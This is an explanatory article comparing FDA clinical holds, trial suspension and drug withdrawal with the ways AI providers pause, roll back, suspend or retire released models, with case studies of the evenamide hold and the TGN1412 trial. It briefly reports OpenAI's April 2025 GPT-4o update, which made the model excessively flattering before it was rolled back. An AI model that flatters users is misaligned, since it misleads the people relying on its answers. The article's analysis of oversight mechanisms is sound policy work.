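# Clinical holds and trial termination compared with pausing or withdrawing released AI models

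## What is a clinical hold, and what does pulling an AI model involve?

A clinical hold is an order by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend a running one. The FDA issues the order to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, nobody may receive the drug if the trial has not begun. If the trial is already running, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants, and existing participants normally stop receiving it unless the FDA lets them continue in the interest of their safety.

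Unlike a clinical hold, pulling an AI model has no official definition. The phrase covers anything from switching off one function for a few weeks to ending all access permanently, and who can do it depends on how the model reached its users. A hold and a withdrawal can both stop further exposure to something that may be doing harm, but how much of the earlier exposure they can reverse varies a good deal from one drug or model to the next.

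### From the first dose to the pharmacy

A new drug starts in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, manufacturing information, the study plans and details of the doctors who will run the trial. Testing in people then usually goes through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 includes the first-in-human trial and examines how the body handles the drug and how much of it people can tolerate. In Phase 2, patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for early signs of benefit and for common short-term side effects. Phase 3 is the large test of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, gives typical figures:

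| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

If each percentage refers to the drugs that entered that phase, only six or seven in every hundred drugs that start Phase 1 get past Phase 3. Experimental drugs are usually stopped at some point, but the FDA says clinical holds are rare when it reviews new INDs, and that it more often sends comments meant to improve the trial.

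A sponsor with adequate results, normally from two large controlled trials, can file a marketing application. If the FDA approves it, the drug goes on sale, and Phase 4 studies monitor several thousand more patients.

A drug can be stopped at four points on this path, which differ most in how many people have taken it by then. The FDA can put a hold on a proposed trial before anyone has taken the drug. During a trial, the FDA can impose a hold for reasons that include an unreasonable risk to participants, or the sponsor can stop the trial voluntarily. At approval, the FDA can decline the application by sending a complete response letter, which is different from a "complete response", the sponsor's answer to every deficiency named in a hold. Finally, an approved drug can be removed from sale, which is called post-market withdrawal. By then, the people exposed include every patient who took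 it after approval.

The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds (Revised)* (2000) distinguishes complete holds from partial ones. A partial hold stops only some of the work under an IND, such as one trial, one dose or new enrolment.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of trials, distinguishes between trials that are suspended, terminated and withdrawn. According to its definitions, as reproduced by the University of North Carolina, a "suspended" trial has stopped early but may start again, while a "terminated" trial has stopped early and will not restart. A "withdrawn" trial stopped before it enrolled its first participant, whereas withdrawing a marketed drug means taking it off sale. Termination does not always indicate harm. The MRCT Center's *Clinical Research Glossary* lists safety problems among the reasons, but also low enrolment and early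 results so good that continuing would be unethical.

### How an AI model reaches its users

The AI models discussed here consist largely of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. Training sets their values, and anyone with the full set and enough computing power can run the model. The ability to stop a model therefore depends first on who has a copy of the weights.

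*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing an AI model on a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar table with seven rows and more recent examples. Hosted models, which run on servers the provider controls, are towards the closed end. People use them through an app, a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The report's example of API access is Anthropic's Claude 4. Models with open weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are closer to the open end, and users can download them and run them on their own computers.

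A model can also be built into a product that people use for another purpose, such as a search engine. The same model can be released in more than one of these ways. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI offered it through a web application, DreamStudio, which ran on the company's own hosted services, and also made the model available for download. Closing DreamStudio would not have affected the downloads.

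The last route is the silent update, in which a provider changes a hosted model that people already use. Users don't have to install anything and may not be told. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. Because the provider controls the servers, it can also reverse an update without asking anyone. With open weights, a developer can neither update users' copies nor reverse an update in this way, because it cannot guarantee that users will adopt a new version (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

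### What stopping means for a model

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, sorts measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, and permitted uses, plus outright shutdown. Four terms describe most of what companies do in practice.

A *feature pause*, the closest equivalent to a partial hold, switches off one function while the rest of the product stays available. A provider might stop customers from fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own data) or stop the model from browsing the web.

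A *rollback* replaces a released version of a model with the previous one. OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update that had made GPT‑4o excessively flattering, and completing the rollback took about 24 hours. Medicine has no close equivalent, because doctors can only move patients back to an older treatment one at a time, with each patient's cooperation.

A *suspension* cuts off all access to a model but allows for its later return. *Deployment Corrections* includes among its shutdown options a moratorium on putting the model back into service until an independent review approves it. This option is the closest to a clinical hold because someone other than the developer decides on the restart, but the paper proposes it as a tool for developers, not as a regulator's power. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company discovers misuse and limits how many requests customers can send per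 hour, but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. The FDA's exception for enrolled patients has a similar rationale, since a sudden stop may be more dangerous for some people.

*Retirement* is the planned, permanent end of access. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a model goes from active to legacy (no more updates), then to deprecated (still working, with an end date and a recommended replacement) and finally to retired, when requests to it fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so retirement does not in itself indicate harm, just as ending a trial that could not find enough volunteers does not. However, OpenAI reserves the right in its *Deprecations* to retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons, with as much notice as is reasonably possible.

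Retiring a hosted model may not be permanent, because the owner usually still has the model's file and has chosen not to run it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Claude Opus 3 stayed available to paying subscribers after its formal retirement, as Anthropic explained in an update on the model.

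A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot withdraw the copies that others hold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the actions available to a host, which can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. It can do little more than take down its own download page and publish a corrected version.

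### Permission before release, and the number of people exposed

Under the US federal rules in the eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, a sponsor may not begin a drug trial until its investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect, and may not sell or test-market the drug while it is under investigation. The FDA does not have to approve the trial explicitly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) provides that an IND goes into effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold first. Once a hold is in place, the FDA has thirty days to answer the sponsor's complete response, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped until the agency says otherwise.

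Companies release most AI models without first getting outside permission. OpenAI's April 2025 update was typical. The company ran its own evaluations, had its experts try the model, tested it on a small number of users, and decided to launch, although some of the experts had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes FDA-style approval regulation for the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and argues that changes made after deployment are among the risks that seem to warrant it. A drug sponsor must give the FDA grounds to let a trial start, but without a similar requirement for AI, somebody has to find grounds to stop a model after people have begun to use it.

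By that time, a great many people may have used the model. A Phase 1 trial exposes a few dozen people and a large Phase 3 trial about 3,000, and even at the fastest pace in the FDA's figures, successive phases take well over a year to reach that number. OpenAI began rolling out its update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, or roughly 167,000 for every participant in a Phase 3 trial of 3,000. The 500 million covers the whole service, so it is only an upper limit on how many people used the new version in the few days before its removal, but it is a fair measure of how many people one update can reach.

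### Trial drug or marketed drug?

For these reasons a trial drug is often the wrong counterpart for a released model. Trial participants are few, and they have joined an experiment. The study plan fixes who may take part, which examinations they will have and when, so that if something goes wrong the investigators know whom to call. The users of a chatbot are more like patients who take a marketed drug. They are numerous and varied, they use the product for purposes of their own, and nobody examines them on a schedule. (The provider of a hosted model does have one advantage over a drug maker, in that it can watch use as it happens.)

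A marketed drug is also an imperfect comparison for a released AI model, because the drug has passed three phases of trials and been approved. A released model can reach as many people as a marketed drug after only tests that its developer largely chose and judged itself.

Some AI releases resemble clinical trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups. Stopping the release while the group is small is similar to suspending a Phase 1 study. Clinical holds are therefore the better comparison for limited tests and for the question of who decides on a restart. Post-market withdrawal fits better once a model is in general use.

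### Two meanings of reversibility

Calling an exposure reversible can mean that someone can withdraw the product, so that nobody else is exposed to it, or that someone can undo the effects it has already had. An exposure is often reversible in one sense but not the other.

When writers on AI policy call the release of open weights irreversible, they usually mean that the model itself cannot be recalled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the word because users can copy, modify and redistribute a downloaded model beyond the developer's view or influence. This is true of harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so it does not show whether anyone has been harmed. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that developers who cannot see how people use a model, or trace misuse to its source, will find harm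 harder both to prevent and to remedy.

The reverse can happen with a hosted model, when the provider withdraws it completely but its effects remain. *Deployment Corrections* gives the example of a model that explains how to design a new pathogen. Once the user has the text, the potential damage is done, so the paper favours automatic filters that act before the answer leaves the server. Shutting the model down afterwards would only prevent further answers.

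Drug law has the same gap. If the FDA terminates an IND, the eCFR requires the sponsor to end every trial under it and to recall or otherwise dispose of all unused supplies of the drug. Doses that participants have already taken cannot be recalled, and what happens to them depends on the drug and the participant's body.

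## Who can halt a drug trial, and on what grounds?

A hold can prevent only further doses, so its benefit depends on how early the FDA can act and how much evidence it needs. The FDA needs little evidence and does not have to wait for an injury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (21 CFR 312.42, 2010), it can stop a trial because it finds the risk to participants unreasonable, or because the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk.

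The sponsor can also stop a trial at any time, and the ethics committee that approved the trial can suspend its approval. But when the FDA orders a hold, the sponsor can no longer decide alone when to restart.

### The first thirty days

FDA reviewers have thirty days to object to a new IND before it automatically takes effect. Two centers do most of these reviews. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies.

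The FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026) sets out CBER's procedure. Each reviewer examines one part of the application and raises any possible reason for a hold with the team. CBER aims to put its questions to the sponsor by day 21, which leaves time for an answer. The team's recommendation must reach the director of the clinical division at least two business days before the deadline, and the director makes the decision. CDER also allows only a division director to impose a hold, according to the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). It instructs its reviewers not to demand, at this early stage, the kind of evidence that a marketing application would need.

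The FDA can put a Phase 1 trial on hold if it finds any of the following:

- The trial exposes, or would expose, participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators named in the IND lack the scientific training and experience to run it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
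- The IND does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children.

The rule against excluding people who could have children keeps sponsors from being too cautious, though it has exceptions, such as studies that concern only one sex. The other four grounds protect participants. The missing-information ground is especially useful to the FDA because the sponsor must show that the risk is acceptable.

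Findings in animals can be enough to halt part of a trial. The FDA imposed a partial hold on a trial in which doctors injected a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy into the fluid around the spinal cord, because a separate experiment in monkeys had found damage to clusters of nerve cells near the spinal cord. The monkeys had no apparent symptoms. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that enrolment stopped when four of the 24 patients planned for the highest dose had joined. The researchers searched the patients' records for signs of similar damage and found none. The FDA lifted the hold in July 2021, after seeing longer animal studies.

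All the Phase 1 grounds still apply in Phases 2 and 3, and the FDA can also stop a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It can stop a trial that lacks an adequate control group if, for example, the trial is drawing volunteers away from a properly controlled one, or there is not enough of the drug for both. In these two situations the agency ordinarily stops only new enrolment, and people already taking the drug can continue.

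### From a concern to an order

Before it issues a hold, the FDA must try to discuss the problem with the sponsor and resolve it, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The FDA's biologics centre, CBER, may skip this discussion if it tries to reach the sponsor and cannot. If the talks fail, the agency can impose the hold by telephone. It must say which studies the hold covers and briefly explain why, and give the sponsor a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days. Both CBER and the FDA's drug centre, CDER, use this letter to explain what the sponsor should do about each problem.

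Participants already taking the drug normally have to stop. However, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), the FDA may let them continue if the potential benefits outweigh the risks, as they might for a patient who is responding to a cancer drug and has no good alternative.

### What sponsors objected to in 1987

The FDA put these rules into the regulations in 1987. In the preamble to the final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, it responded to commenters who disagreed about whether poor science alone should be enough to stop a trial. One wanted the design ground to cover Phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can judge whether a study is safe without closely examining its scientific merits. Several others wanted to remove the ground altogether because they thought the FDA should not stop a trial over the agency's own scientific opinions.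 Another argued that only a well-founded concern for safety should interrupt a planned trial, since it may represent a large investment of time and money.

The FDA kept the ground for Phases 2 and 3. It argued that a study that cannot answer its research question exposes people to risk for no scientific or regulatory value, and that stopping it early saves development time in the long run. It acknowledged that holds are costly and disruptive, and said it had chosen the words "clearly deficient" to put a substantial burden on itself. For Phase 1, it decided to defer to sponsors on design to avoid impeding early-stage innovation. It admitted that some poorly designed studies might go ahead as a result, but thought this unlikely to happen often and noted that it would still have reviewed their safety.

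That reply does not fully answer the objection about Phase 1. If a badly designed Phase 3 trial is wrong because its participants take risks for nothing, a badly designed Phase 1 trial is wrong for the same reason, however carefully the FDA has checked its safety. The best defence of treating the two phases differently is probably that a Phase 1 trial involves far fewer people.

Sponsors also wanted more warning. One comment asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to speak to the responsible official first. Another proposed that a hold should not take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA refused both requests. It replied that it has only thirty days to review a new IND, and that sponsors can change a running trial significantly without telling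 the agency in advance. It said it could not promise a fixed period of notice because the right amount depended on how imminent the danger was and who was available to talk.

The FDA did concede some narrower points. One commenter asked whether it would halt a study with six investigators if one was unqualified. The FDA answered that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part, and it added a requirement to name the studies a hold covers. It also required itself to explain a hold when imposing it, but doubled the deadline for the written explanation from 15 days to 30.

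Sponsors have continued to complain that holds come without warning. In November 2019 the biotechnology company Regenxbio sued the FDA over two holds, claiming that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. According to the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline While Those For Drugs Hit* (2023), the FDA removed the hold in January 2020. Instead of suing, a sponsor can ask the agency to reconsider, but its trial stays stopped in the meantime.

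### Inactive status, termination and a sponsor's own pause

An IND continues to exist during a hold. If every trial under it remains on hold for a year or more, the FDA can move the IND to inactive status under 21 CFR 312.45. In 1987 the agency described this as a way to "clear the books". The FDA must notify the sponsor first, and an unresolved dispute about the hold may be a reason to keep the IND active. After five years of inactivity, the FDA can propose to terminate the IND, although the sponsor may later file another.

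Termination ends the IND itself. Several of the grounds, which 21 CFR 312.44 lists, concern the sponsor's conduct. They include running a trial in a substantially different way from the plan, promoting the drug commercially, making untrue statements of material fact, and failing to report serious and unexpected side effects promptly. In Phases 2 and 3, convincing evidence that the drug does not work is also a ground. (The 1987 draft left out the word "not", and would have allowed the FDA to terminate a trial because the drug was effective.)

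Terminating an IND is slower than imposing a hold. The FDA normally has to propose the termination and give the sponsor a chance to respond, and it generally does so only after trying informal talks or a hold. It can terminate an IND at once only if continuing would be an immediate and substantial danger to people's health. A hold is thus the FDA's way to stop a trial quickly, and termination usually follows if the problem can't be fixed or the sponsor has behaved badly enough.

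Sponsors also pause trials themselves. In early 2026 Aardvark Therapeutics voluntarily paused a Phase 3 trial of a drug for the extreme hunger caused by Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder. BioWorld's *Uniqure falls as FDA demands new trial for Huntington’s gene therapy* reports that routine monitoring in a separate study of healthy volunteers had found reversible effects on the heart at doses above the intended dose. In principle, a sponsor that pauses a trial can decide for itself when to restart it. However, if a sponsor tells CBER, the FDA's biologics center, that it has stopped a trial for safety reasons, CBER can impose a hold without first trying to resolve the matter, and the sponsor then needs the FDA's permission to resume.

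In China, sponsors seem to make nearly all decisions to halt drug trials. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found that 298 of 9,542 registered trials (about 3%) had been suspended, all by their sponsors.

A sponsor may also act on the trial's results so far. In many trials neither the sponsor nor the doctors know which participants are receiving the drug, so an independent data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results for them. It can recommend stopping for harm, for clear benefit, or because the trial has become very unlikely to show a benefit (futility). It can also ask for a closer look. In July 2014 the French sponsor of a septic shock trial suspended it after such a committee asked for a careful examination of serious adverse events, according to *Design and conduct of the activated protein C and corticosteroids for human septic shock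 (APROCCHSS) trial*. The same sponsor had suspended the trial in 2011 because the manufacturer had withdrawn one of the drugs from the market and would not supply any more.

### How common are holds?

The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* explains that the agency studied holds because patients with rare diseases complained that drug development was too slow. Two of its researchers, Lapteva and Pariser, examined all 1,410 initial investigational new drug applications that its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research received from October 2012 to September 2013. The FDA put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within thirty days, and more than half of those became active within a year. The hold rate was similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers.

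Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for the holds, ahead of clinical concerns and animal toxicology. 21 CFR 312.42 does not mention manufacturing, but the FDA explained in 1987 that a manufacturing defect would justify a hold if it put participants at unreasonable risk. Leaving out manufacturing data may also justify a hold, because the FDA may then lack the information it needs to assess the risk.

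Lapteva and Pariser counted only new applications. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, obtained CBER's figures through a freedom of information request. It also published annual totals for CDER, which include partial holds.

| What the count covers | Period | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| CDER, new INDs held in the first 30 days | October 2012 to September 2013 | 125 |
| CDER, all holds | 2012 | 198 |
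| CDER, all holds | 2018 | 234 |
| CDER, all holds (259 full, 121 partial) | Fiscal year 2022 | 380 |
| CBER, cell and gene therapies | 2018 | 147 |
| CBER, cell and gene therapies | 2022 | 70 |
| CBER, other products | 2022 | 45 |

Holds on drugs rose by about 60% between 2018 and 2022, while holds on cell and gene therapies halved. CDER had 15,124 INDs with some activity in 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*. If the number was similar in 2022, that year's 380 holds amounted to roughly one for every 40 active INDs.

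Trials of new cell and gene therapies are much more likely to be put on hold. Outsourced Pharma (2024), citing the FDA, reports that 126 of the 585 INDs submitted for them in 2021–2023 (about 22%) went on hold within the first thirty days. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports an official's figures showing that the rate for biological products fell from 26% of INDs in fiscal year 2021 to 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024. The official credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and better staff training.

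If conversations can prevent so many holds, some of the earlier ones may have been avoidable. Two members of Congress made this complaint to CBER in 2023, and Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told the Pink Sheet that the agency raises questions at the last minute to give itself more time. Peter Marks, then CBER's director, blamed inexperienced sponsors and missing information, but acknowledged that his staff's workload also contributed. A hold is therefore weak evidence that a drug is dangerous, since it may mean only that the paperwork was incomplete when the thirty days ended.

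Other counts are hard to reconcile with these. The Wall Street Journal found an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021 and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December, according to an excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). The Pink Sheet's figures for 2022 add up to 495. The Journal's count may be higher because it counted trials rather than INDs, and one hold can stop several trials, but this is a guess. A list described by CGTLive (2024) contains only 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024, probably because it leaves out holds that never became public.

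### The hold on evenamide

Evenamide is an experimental drug for people with schizophrenia whom existing medicines have not helped. Its developer, the Italian company Newron, opened a Phase 3 trial called ENIGMA-TRS 2 in the United States in December 2025. On 29 April 2026, Newron (2026) announced that the FDA had stopped new patients from enrolling at the American sites after the company reported the sudden death of a participant at a site in another country.

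The doctor running that site judged the death to be unrelated to the drug. The trial's independent safety board also reviewed it and concluded that the study should continue as planned, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA hits Newron's phase 3 schizophrenia trial with clinical hold in US*. The FDA imposed the hold anyway. Pharmaphorum's *Newron charts course forward for stalled schizophrenia drug* reported that the company met the agency in July to discuss changes to the trial and thought it might have found a way forward. In September, however, the FDA decided to keep the hold.

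Newron had received the FDA's written reasons by early October. Across all studies of evenamide, the FDA had noted four deaths among patients who took the drug and one among patients who took a placebo. Evenamide blocks sodium channels, which help carry electrical signals in nerves and the heart. Some other drugs that block these channels can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA regarded the four deaths as a potential safety signal because nobody could definitively rule out afterwards that a fatal heart rhythm had caused them.

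Newron disagrees. The investigators considered three of the deaths unrelated to evenamide and the fourth "possibly related", because two autopsies had failed to find a definite cause. The company says that more than 10,000 heart tracings from about 700 people who took the drug have shown no pattern of abnormalities. It also compares the death rates in two ways:

| | Evenamide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
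| Deaths | 4 | 1 |
| Share of patients who died | 0.56% | 0.27% |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years | 1.31 | 1.81 |

The percentage of patients who died was twice as high on evenamide as on placebo, but the number of deaths per patient-year was lower. The two measures differ because the evenamide patients were treated for longer, which left more time for a death to occur. Newron's percentages imply about 710 patients on evenamide and 370 on placebo, and its rates imply about 305 patient-years on evenamide and 55 on placebo. That averages to about five months of treatment for each evenamide patient and less than two for each placebo patient.

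Adjusting for time is sensible, but the comparison is still unreliable because it depends on a single placebo death. The placebo rate would have been zero if that patient had survived, and about 3.6 per 100 patient-years if one more had died. These numbers are compatible with both a harmless drug and one that occasionally kills. People with schizophrenia are more likely than others of their age to die suddenly, which gives Newron a plausible explanation for the deaths but would also make a fatal side effect difficult to spot.

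The FDA could halt the trial without proving that the drug caused the deaths. It needed only grounds to find that the risk was unreasonable, or that there was too little information to assess it, and a plausible mechanism together with unexplained deaths can provide either. This standard will sometimes stop a drug that is safe, which is a loss to patients with few alternatives. But if the FDA had to prove causation first, it would have to let more people take the drug until enough had died to make the statistics clear.

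The hold began before any American had received evenamide in ENIGMA-TRS 2, so it prevented all exposure at the trial's American sites. The FDA can stop work under a US IND, but authorities in countries such as Argentina and India decide whether patients there may enrol. Newron kept recruiting outside the United States and, when the FDA refused to lift the hold in September, announced that it would add sites in Europe, Asia and Latin America. It still planned to enrol at least 400 people, so the hold may have changed where participants live more than how many take the drug.

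ENIGMA-TRS 1, a sister trial with no American sites, finished enrolling in October with 618 patients in 19 countries. On 1 December 2026, cash.ch's *Newron geben nach den Kursverlusten vom Montag nur noch leicht nach* (2026) reported that enrolment in ENIGMA-TRS 2 was still suspended in the United States but continuing abroad.

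## What followed when first-in-human trials injured volunteers?

The hold on evenamide began before any American in its new trial had received the drug. In the four trials below, volunteers were injured before anyone stopped the drug. The harm took about an hour to appear in London in 2006, less than a day at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, several days of dosing in Rennes in 2016, and nine weeks or more at the US National Institutes of Health in 1993. People had taken the drug in the 1993 trial before, but for much shorter periods. The delay largely determined how many people had taken the drug by the time anyone stopped it, and how much stopping could still help them.

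### London, 13 March 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that bound to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which direct much of the immune response. Its developer, TeGenero, expected it to activate mainly regulatory T cells, which restrain the others, and hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers, tested the drug on healthy men in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital.

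According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the plan was to divide 32 volunteers into four groups of eight, with six in each group receiving the drug and two a placebo. The first group's dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), and later groups would get 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg. The researchers would observe each group for at least 14 days before dosing the next, but within a group they left only ten minutes between volunteers. The first man received the drug at 8.00 and the sixth at 9.00. According to the volunteers' information sheet, the dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons".

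*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is a report on the six men by the doctors who treated them. Five of the men developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. All six had back pain, then fever and falling blood pressure. Within 16 hours they were all in intensive care, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to activate one another. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of them lost patches of tissue on his fingers and toes.

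The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), suspended the trial the next day. It found no fault in the drug's manufacture and no departure from the approved plan, so the problem lay in the plan. The ethics committee had been informed, in a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be excluded. The Royal Statistical Society found that neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor had questioned the ten-minute intervals. The blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

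### The starting dose

TeGenero derived the first dose from animal tests. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation on behalf of a British industry taskforce, reconstructs the calculation:

1. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg without observable harm.
2. The equivalent dose in people, after a conversion for body size, was 16 mg/kg.
3. The standard method divides this by at least ten, which gives 1.6 mg/kg.
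4. TeGenero divided it by 160 instead and arrived at 0.1 mg/kg.

The volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, but this margin protects people only if the drug acts about as strongly in them as in the animals. The cytokine storm came from effector memory T cells, which carry CD28 in humans. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that these cells lack CD28 in the monkeys, which nobody knew in 2006. Even a very large dose in monkeys could therefore reveal little about the danger to people. According to *Living in LALA land?*, researchers also seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which has to attach to a second kind of receptor before the T cells respond.

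An alternative is to start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). One way to estimate it is to calculate what share of the receptors the drug would occupy:

share occupied = C / (C + K)

The share of receptors occupied is C / (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg, which in 2.5 litres of plasma makes C about 18.7 nanomolar. K is 1.88 nanomolar, so the share is 18.7 / 20.58, or about 91%. (Sims's slightly fuller calculation gives 90%.) Such a high share may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor. TGN1412 activated its receptor, and for such drugs Sims suggests starting below 10%, which means about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers received.

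A second estimate, about 0.003 mg/kg, came from a laboratory test in which human T cells responded to the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived. Neither estimate is exact, and nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength, but both estimates are far below the dose used in the trial. Sims also cautions that the method has no simple formula and that a safe first dose is only a first step, because later increases will eventually reach the range in which the drug acts.

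TGN1412's later history suggests that the volunteers' injuries were due more to the dose than to the drug. TeGenero went bankrupt, and a Russian investor bought the rights and renamed the antibody TAB08. The new developer, TheraMAB, tested it in people at 0.1% of the London dose and saw no serious side effects, according to the limbic, a medical news site. BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) reported that it had passed this first stage in 2013 and was in trials for rheumatoid arthritis. *The rise and fall of the CD28 superagonist TGN1412*, a personal account of the drug's development, explains that the high dose activated both regulatory and effector memory cells, while the low dose activated only the regulatory cells, as TeGenero had intended. *The return of the prodigal son and the extraordinary development route* (Kenter and Cohen, 2015) attributes the original failure to inadequate development.

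### One person first

Better dose calculations make a disaster less likely, but they can still be wrong. Staggered dosing limits how many people a mistake can injure. In its simplest form, called sentinel dosing, one person receives the drug first, and the others wait until a reaction has had time to appear.

Suppose six people are to receive a drug ten minutes apart, and it causes a violent reaction an hour after each dose. The sixth person gets the drug at 50 minutes, ten minutes before the first falls ill, so all six will have the reaction. The number of people exposed before the first reaction is the delay before the reaction divided by the interval between doses, rounded up, up to the size of the group.

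| Dosing plan for six people | People dosed before the first reaction |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes apart | 6 |
| Twenty minutes apart | 3 |
| Thirty minutes apart | 2 |
| One person a day ahead of the rest | 1 |

With a sentinel, a volunteer dosed before the others, the researchers would have had 23 hours after the first symptoms to cancel the other five doses. In London, the second volunteer received a placebo, so the sixth dose of the drug began exactly an hour after the first. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so stopping at the first complaint could have spared only the last one or two men.

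Dosing one volunteer first, as a sentinel, gives no warning about the drug if that volunteer receives a placebo. If two of eight volunteers are randomly assigned a placebo, there is a one in four chance that the first is one of them. The Royal Statistical Society discusses a design that avoids this by dosing volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, with a sufficient wait between pairs. Six pairs would need five waits. At a day each, these would have added less than a week to a step that TeGenero already planned to follow with two weeks of observation. The working party saw no compelling reason to dose people together apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements.

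How long to wait between dosing volunteers depends on the drug. TeGenero had some data for choosing an interval, because in its monkeys some cytokines had peaked two hours after the dose and another only after 24 hours. The cytokine levels were low, but *TGN1412*, a review of the case, lists them among the warnings that should have prompted more caution.

The government appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to review the case. The group concluded that TeGenero's animal studies had met the regulations but failed to predict a safe dose, according to Science|Business's *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that the group's 22 recommendations included giving the first dose in similar trials to one person and then waiting. The group also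 called for independent expert advice before high-risk trials, a new approach to setting starting doses, and a database of adverse results.

From 1 May 2006, before the group reported, the MHRA refused to authorise a first-in-human trial of any monoclonal antibody, or of a drug that acted on the immune system in a new way, without a further expert opinion. European regulators later issued a guideline on starting doses, which they revised after the trial in Rennes.

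### The University of Pennsylvania, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a genetic disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania were testing a modified adenovirus that carried a working copy of the gene into the liver. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* describes a plan to raise the dose gradually across six groups of three or four people, from 2 billion to 600 billion viral particles per kilogram.

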